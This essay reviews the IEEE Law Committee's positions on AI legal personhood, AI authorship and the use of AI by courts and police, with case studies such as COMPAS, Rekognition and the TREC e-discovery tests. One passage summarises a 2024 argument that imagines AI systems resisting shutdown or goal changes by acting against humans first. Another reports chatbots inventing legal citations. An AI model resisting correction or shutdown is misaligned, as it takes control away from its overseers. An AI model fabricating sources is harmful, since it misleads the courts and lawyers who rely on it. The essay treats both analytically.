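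Two of the committee's members, Thomas Burri and Tom Grant, had written an article with Bayern and others in 2017 on how company law could accommodate autonomous systems, and they saw possible uses for this. The committee was more cautious and advised governments to look for such loopholes in their laws on business organisations and to amend those laws "if appropriate". Another article on its reading list, Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), gives the strongest reason to do so. LoPucki warned that companies run by software would appeal to criminals, because nobody could imprison the manager, and that American states compete for company registrations and so have little incentive to refuse such companies.

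Wyoming gave an example of that competition in 2021, when it began to let organisations that are partly run by blockchain software register as limited liability companies. These companies still need members, so they are not ownerless like the company Bayern describes.

### Scholars for and against

In 2017 Grant also co-wrote the best-known case against personhood, with the lawyer Mihailis Diamantis and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who co-chaired another IEEE committee, on affective computing. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, the three regarded electronic personhood as "not at all" absurd. The law can make almost anything a person, so the test is whether doing so serves the purposes of the legal system.

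The Law Chapter of Ethically Aligned Design argues that an AI system should not be a legal person. The moral interests that personhood might protect are highly uncertain, but an electronic person would certainly be difficult to hold to account. A fine deters a company because its owners lose money, and prison deters people because they value their freedom. A program may care about neither money nor freedom, and its makers could use its legal status to avoid liability themselves.

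Separate legal personality has shielded an organisation's members from its debts before. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up to stabilise the price of tin, collapsed in 1985 with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the council was a separate legal person and that its member states did not have to pay its creditors, even though the states were wealthy and easy to find.

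Lawrence Solum had treated the question more sympathetically in 1992. He imagined an AI system that manages a trust, which is property that one party holds for the benefit of another. At first the system advises a human trustee, then it makes nearly all the decisions, and eventually someone asks why a human trustee is still needed. One objection is that a machine cannot compensate beneficiaries for its mistakes, and Solum replied that it could carry insurance. He took more seriously the objection that a trustee must use judgment when something unexpected happens. On wider rights, he thought people would have reason to treat a system as a person if it behaved like one and the science of the mind supported the comparison.

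Solum's answer on insurance addresses compensation but not deterrence. The insurer pays the claims, but someone has to pay the premiums, and if that is the system's owner, the owner could have been liable from the start.

Recent defenders of legal personhood for AI emphasize the benefits to humans more than what machines deserve. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider a possible conflict between humans and powerful AI systems with goals of their own. If humans can switch a system off or change its goals whenever they like, the system has reason to act against them first, and humans have reason to restrain it before it does. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other. Salib and Goldstein would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. A system that profits from trade would then risk losing those profits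 if it started a conflict.

This argument satisfies the committee's rule that humanity's interest must come first, so the rule does not by itself exclude personhood. But the argument assumes that the system has fairly stable goals, believes that courts will protect its rights, and expects to gain more from trade than from taking what it wants, all of which are hard to check. It also gives little support for making a delivery robot a legal person.

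Other proposals would give AI systems only some parts of legal personhood. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can divide up to solve particular problems. A court could then penalize an ownerless agent without deciding whether it is conscious. Maritime law is somewhat similar, since a creditor can sue a ship and have it sold when the owner is out of reach. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, so that developers have a clear body of law to build into them. Both proposals fit the committee's category of a status short of full personhood, and they avoid most of the committee's objections if the humans behind a system remain liable. For ownerless agents, the most useful of these ideas seems to be a fund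 that can be seized, as a ship can under maritime law.

### Statutes against AI personhood

American legislators have mostly rejected legal personhood for AI outright. In 2022 Idaho enacted a law denying personhood to AI, animals, elements of the environment and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded the same things from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI. Grouping AI with animals and the environment suggests that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns to give rights to rivers and lakes as they were about AI.

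These laws go further than the committee did. Its conclusion was provisional and came with conditions for reconsidering it, while the statutes include no such conditions. They may also leave the loophole open, because the legal person in Bayern's scheme is the company, not the AI, and a ban on AI personhood does not obviously affect it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the loophole more directly. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and also bar them from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager.

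### Authors and inventors

Courts have dealt with a machine's legal capacity most directly in disputes over copyright and patents. In 2016 IEEE proposed that when an AI product relies on human interaction to create something, the human user should be treated as the author or inventor and receive the same protection as if they had worked without AI. IEEE had dropped this rule by 2019.

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the opposite position by naming his machines as the sole creators of a picture and two inventions. He lost almost everywhere, including in a US appeals court, which ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be human, and in the UK Supreme Court, which reached the same result in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent, but its patent office does not check whether applications meet the substantive legal requirements.

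The copyright case has the closest connection to personhood. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright law requires a human author. The court pointed out that copyright belongs to the author from the start, and a machine cannot own property. The term of protection also depends on the author's lifetime, and the right can pass to heirs. Companies can count as authors of what their employees create, but a human still creates the work. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal.

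These rulings are compatible with the 2016 rule, because Thaler claimed that no human had created the works. But the rule conflicts with American practice on ordinary users, because it would give full copyright to someone who typed one sentence and accepted the first picture. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing prompts does not generally give a person enough control over the result to be its author, so copyright covers only what the human contributed, such as later editing or arrangement. A Beijing court took a view closer to IEEE's in 2023, when it recognised a man as the author of an image because he had chosen the prompts and adjusted the settings.

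## When courts and police may rely on AI

Between 2016 and 2019, the Law Committee dropped its ban on court decisions made by AI and instead asked what a judge, lawyer or police officer would need to know about a system before relying on it.

### The rules of 2016

Version 1 covered any government decision that affects individual rights, such as a finding of benefit fraud. IEEE told governments not to use systems that could not account for the law and facts behind a decision or risk score, and not to establish fraud by statistical analysis alone. Australia's government did roughly what IEEE warned against in its Robodebt scheme. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

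The committee also wanted an audit trail for each case, showing who recorded the facts and which rules the system applied in every "mini-decision". Courts would be able to review any decision by a state authority, and the parties and their lawyers would have access to all the data the system used or generated. People would also be able to appeal to a human if the system missed something unusual about their situation.

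This kind of audit trail suits a program that applies written rules, such as a pension calculator. A neural network computes its output from millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a legal rule, so it has no mini-decisions to list. The committee's fallback for systems whose logic nobody could inspect was to assess their risks and test them rigorously, and testing became the main idea in the First Edition.

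### Informed trust and the four principles

In 2019 IEEE described two risks. One is uninformed adoption, where courts or police use a system without knowing whether it works, or use it for a purpose nobody has tested. The other is uninformed avoidance, where they reject a good system out of general distrust and leave human bias and inconsistency in place. An endnote adds that avoiding a system is prudent if the evidence doesn't exist yet, and is a mistake only when people ignore good evidence. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, which the main text does not make clear.

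The committee's remedy is informed trust, which rests on clear and accurate information about how well a system works and how competent its operators are. It sets four conditions for this trust. Effectiveness requires sound empirical evidence that the system is fit for its purpose. Competence requires the system's creators to specify the skills that operators need, and operators to have them. Accountability requires clear lines of responsibility among the people involved. Transparency requires that people with a stake in the results can get appropriate information about the system.

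The committee called these principles "individually necessary and collectively sufficient", but it soon contradicted the claim that each one is necessary. It wrote that where a well-established measure shows that a system works, the other principles "may not be necessary to establish trust". This weaker claim is more plausible. A lawyer can reasonably trust a search tool without seeing its code if the tool has passed a fair test on the documents in the case. A defendant facing prison needs more, because a program's average accuracy does not show whether it is right about him.

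Whether the four principles are sufficient depends on how broadly one defines effectiveness. The committee compared AI to a weedkiller, which must kill weeds without harming other plants or the person spraying it. A policing system would likewise have to reduce crime without doing too much damage to privacy or fairness. On this broad definition, the four principles may well be sufficient, but only because effectiveness then includes most of the hard moral questions. On a narrower definition they are not, since a dictatorship could use an accurate, well-documented system to find dissidents. The committee conceded in an endnote that competent people can use a system for bad ends.

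The committee was also less neutral about where AI should be used than it claimed. In another endnote, it calls for "great discretion" before relying on AI in sentencing or predictive policing, because no system had consistently shown that it could apply a society's idea of fairness and adapt as that idea changed.

### Effectiveness and the evidence from document search

The committee's best example of effectiveness is e-discovery, the search for relevant evidence in large collections of electronic documents. In an American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for material to hand over to the other.

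Recall and precision measure how well a search has gone. Recall is the percentage of all relevant documents that the search finds, so finding 700 out of 1,000 gives 70% recall. Precision is the percentage of retrieved documents that are relevant, so a search that returns two relevant documents for each irrelevant one has 67% precision. In this example, a search with both scores would return 1,050 documents, including 350 irrelevant ones, and miss 300 relevant ones. Researchers often combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which equals 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision) and is closer to the lower of the two.

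The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested search methods in trials called the TREC Legal Track. NIST's *Overview* explains that one of the 2009 tasks let users refine their searches repeatedly, as lawyers do in practice. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) used data from that task to compare human review with two teams' software-assisted searches on five topics. In such a search, people judge a small number of documents and the computer uses their judgments to classify the rest.

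The human reviewers were law students and lawyers employed by document-review companies. They had read only samples, so Grossman and Cormack estimated how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. If a team disputed a reviewer's judgment, a senior lawyer responsible for the topic decided the correct answer.

| Average over five topics | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-assisted search | 77% | 85% | 80% |
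| Human review (estimated) | 59% | 32% | 36% |

The software-assisted searches were also much cheaper because people had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average, according to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*.

The First Edition slightly overstates the result when it says that the two systems "conclusively" outperformed human reviewers. Most of the advantage was in precision, and on two of the five topics the human reviewers had higher recall. The study also compared two of the most successful teams with ordinary reviewers. William Webber, an information retrieval researcher, reanalysed the data and found that reviewers varied widely and that the best were about as good as the software-assisted teams. The study does show that reading every document is not necessarily the most reliable method, though many lawyers had assumed it was.

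Recall and precision also depend on who decides what is relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite an experiment by Ellen Voorhees of NIST in which three assessors judged the same documents. Each pair of assessors agreed on fewer than half of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant. A recall of 80% therefore means finding 80% of the documents that a particular person would have chosen.

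The First Edition does not name the two winning systems. One belonged to H5, where committee members Nicolas Economou and Bruce Hedin worked. Hedin also helped coordinate the 2009 track. The other belonged to the University of Waterloo, and Cormack and Mojdeh (2009) described it in *Machine Learning for Information Retrieval*. Grossman, Cormack's co-author on the 2011 study, was also on the committee. The results may still be right, since NIST supplied the raw data and the method is public. But the committee called the TREC evaluations "independent" and should have told readers about these connections.

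In 2012 Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, cited the study when he approved the use of such software in Moore v. Publicis, as Grossman and Cormack record in *Selected Court Citations*. He had commented on a draft of the study.

Good results for two systems run by scientists are little evidence that other products work. Grossman and Cormack (2021) later complained about the use of "pseudo-science" to promote e-discovery products marketed as AI. The First Edition recommends testing each system on the task at hand and having governments fund regular public comparisons. It leaves judges to decide how high a score a case requires, because a thorough test may cost more than a small dispute is worth.

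Sentencing tools are much harder to evaluate. A court can learn whether someone it released commits another crime, but not whether someone in prison would have. There is also no agreed measure of fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be correct, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair by both measures. Someone therefore has to choose which measure to use.

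### Competence and the Rekognition test

Amazon's Rekognition can compare a face in a photo with a database of faces. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photos of every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted matches with a similarity score of 80%, but Amazon recommended at least 99% for police work. Amazon also expected a human to check any match before the police acted on it.

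The committee concluded that a police force using the ACLU's settings would usually be using the system incompetently, but that Amazon shared the blame because it had not made its guidance prominent. The committee could have been harder on Amazon, because the ACLU's 80% threshold was the default, so a police force that changed nothing would have used it. In 2019 an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it did not use a threshold at all.

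The test involved about 13 million face comparisons, so 28 errors is a rate of roughly two in a million. At that rate, a single search of five million photos would produce about ten false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce the number, but police searching large databases would probably still get some.

Human checking is a weaker safeguard than Amazon implied. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software linked his driving licence photo to a blurry security video. The person who confirmed the match had seen the thief only in the video. The First Edition warns in general terms that people tend to rely too heavily on the first piece of information they receive. It recommends training, and says that people should be told when a system affects their legal outcome and be able to appeal to a competent human.

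Judges can also misread evidence about a system's performance. In a 2013 case about hip implants, the manufacturer Biomet had used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. Sampling suggested that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the discarded documents were relevant, or about 86,000 to 207,000 documents, which the judge called a "comparatively modest number". The committee cites the case as an example of poor statistical understanding, though the judge also had to consider whether a second search was worth the cost.

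### Transparency and the secret risk score

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, calling him "high risk" partly because of his COMPAS score. Neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how COMPAS had calculated the score, because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

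Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis knew the inputs and the result and could consult studies of the program's accuracy. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account, and the court replied that he had not shown the judge relied on gender. The committee saw this as a paradox, since Loomis could hardly show how gender affected his sentence without knowing how it affected his score.

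The First Edition omits the limits that the court set. Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and reports that contain scores must carry warnings about their weaknesses. These limits help, but a judge may find it hard to disregard a "high risk" label after seeing it.

Loomis would have had a strong claim under Version 1's rules to see how the program worked, because those rules entitled parties to all the information that a government's AI used. The 2019 committee thought full public disclosure was neither necessary nor feasible, and offered a table for deciding who should see what. The table lists 15 kinds of information, from the origin of the training data to the complete source code, and four groups: operators, decision subjects such as defendants, the general public, and a "public interest steward". Of its 60 cells, 59 contain a question mark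 and one contains "N/A".

The committee called the table a preliminary draft, but it could have filled in several cells from its own text. It advised notifying affected people, so a defendant should know that a program has scored him. It also wrote that test results reveal no trade secrets, so there is little reason to withhold them from him.

The public interest steward would be a trusted person who examines sensitive information and answers questions about it without revealing the details. This is a reasonable way to protect source code, but a poor substitute for showing test results to the people affected. The committee itself criticised a New York judge for reviewing the tests of a document search in private, saying that the other side could not gain confidence in results it was unable to examine.

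The committee also hoped that good evidence of effectiveness would make disputes over secret code less important. It sometimes will, but access to the code can reveal problems that testing missed. In 2016 a federal judge in New York gave the defence access to the code of a DNA program the city's crime lab had developed. A defence expert found that the program discarded some data in a way the lab had not disclosed.

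### The crime figures from Memphis

The First Edition's example of good transparency is Blue CRUSH, a program the Memphis police introduced in 2005 to predict where and when crimes were likely. Police leaders held more than 200 community meetings to explain it. According to the committee, the policing it made possible had helped cut overall crime by over 30% and violent crime by 20% by 2013, and the share of cases that one assault unit solved rose from 16% to nearly 70%.

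These figures do not show that Blue CRUSH reduced crime. The committee gave no comparison with similar cities, and the national rate of violent crime fell by about a fifth between 2006 and 2013 anyway. Predicting where crimes will happen also doesn't obviously help detectives solve them. The committee relied on a local magazine article and a case study on the return from IBM's software, which are much weaker evidence than it demanded in its discussion of effectiveness.

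A better test would check how often the predictions come true. The news organisation The Markup ran this test in 2023 on another company's software in Plainfield, New Jersey. Of more than 23,000 predictions, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a precision of under 0.5%.

### Practice and law by 2026

Since 2019 the most visible failures in court have come from lawyers using chatbots. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred such incidents worldwide. These are failures of competence more than of transparency, since a lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up. In 2019 the committee noted that the American Bar Association's ethics guidance did not yet address AI specifically.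 The association issued guidance on AI in 2024, telling lawyers to understand the limits of these tools and check their output.

Judges have had similar trouble. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one and a law clerk had used the search tool Perplexity on the other. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, disclosed his own use of AI in a 2024 opinion. He had asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and he published the exchange in an appendix, which let readers judge how much weight the answers deserved. Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows judges to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions to it.

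Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 comes close to the principle of effectiveness. If a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness to explain it, the output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. Public comment on the proposal closed in February 2026, and the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It would not have helped Loomis even in federal court, because the rules of evidence generally do not apply to sentencing.

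The European Union's AI Act goes further, and since February 2025 has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover programs like Blue CRUSH, which predict where crimes will happen. The Act classes several kinds of police software as high-risk, along with any system that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Developers of high-risk systems must test their accuracy, keep records and provide instructions, and the courts and police forces that use them must assign competent people to oversee them.

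These duties overlap considerably with the four principles of 2019, but on the use of AI in judging, the Act is closer to version 1. Its preamble says that AI may support judges but must not replace them, and unlike the 2016 committee, it does not tie this rule to the current abilities of AI. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027.
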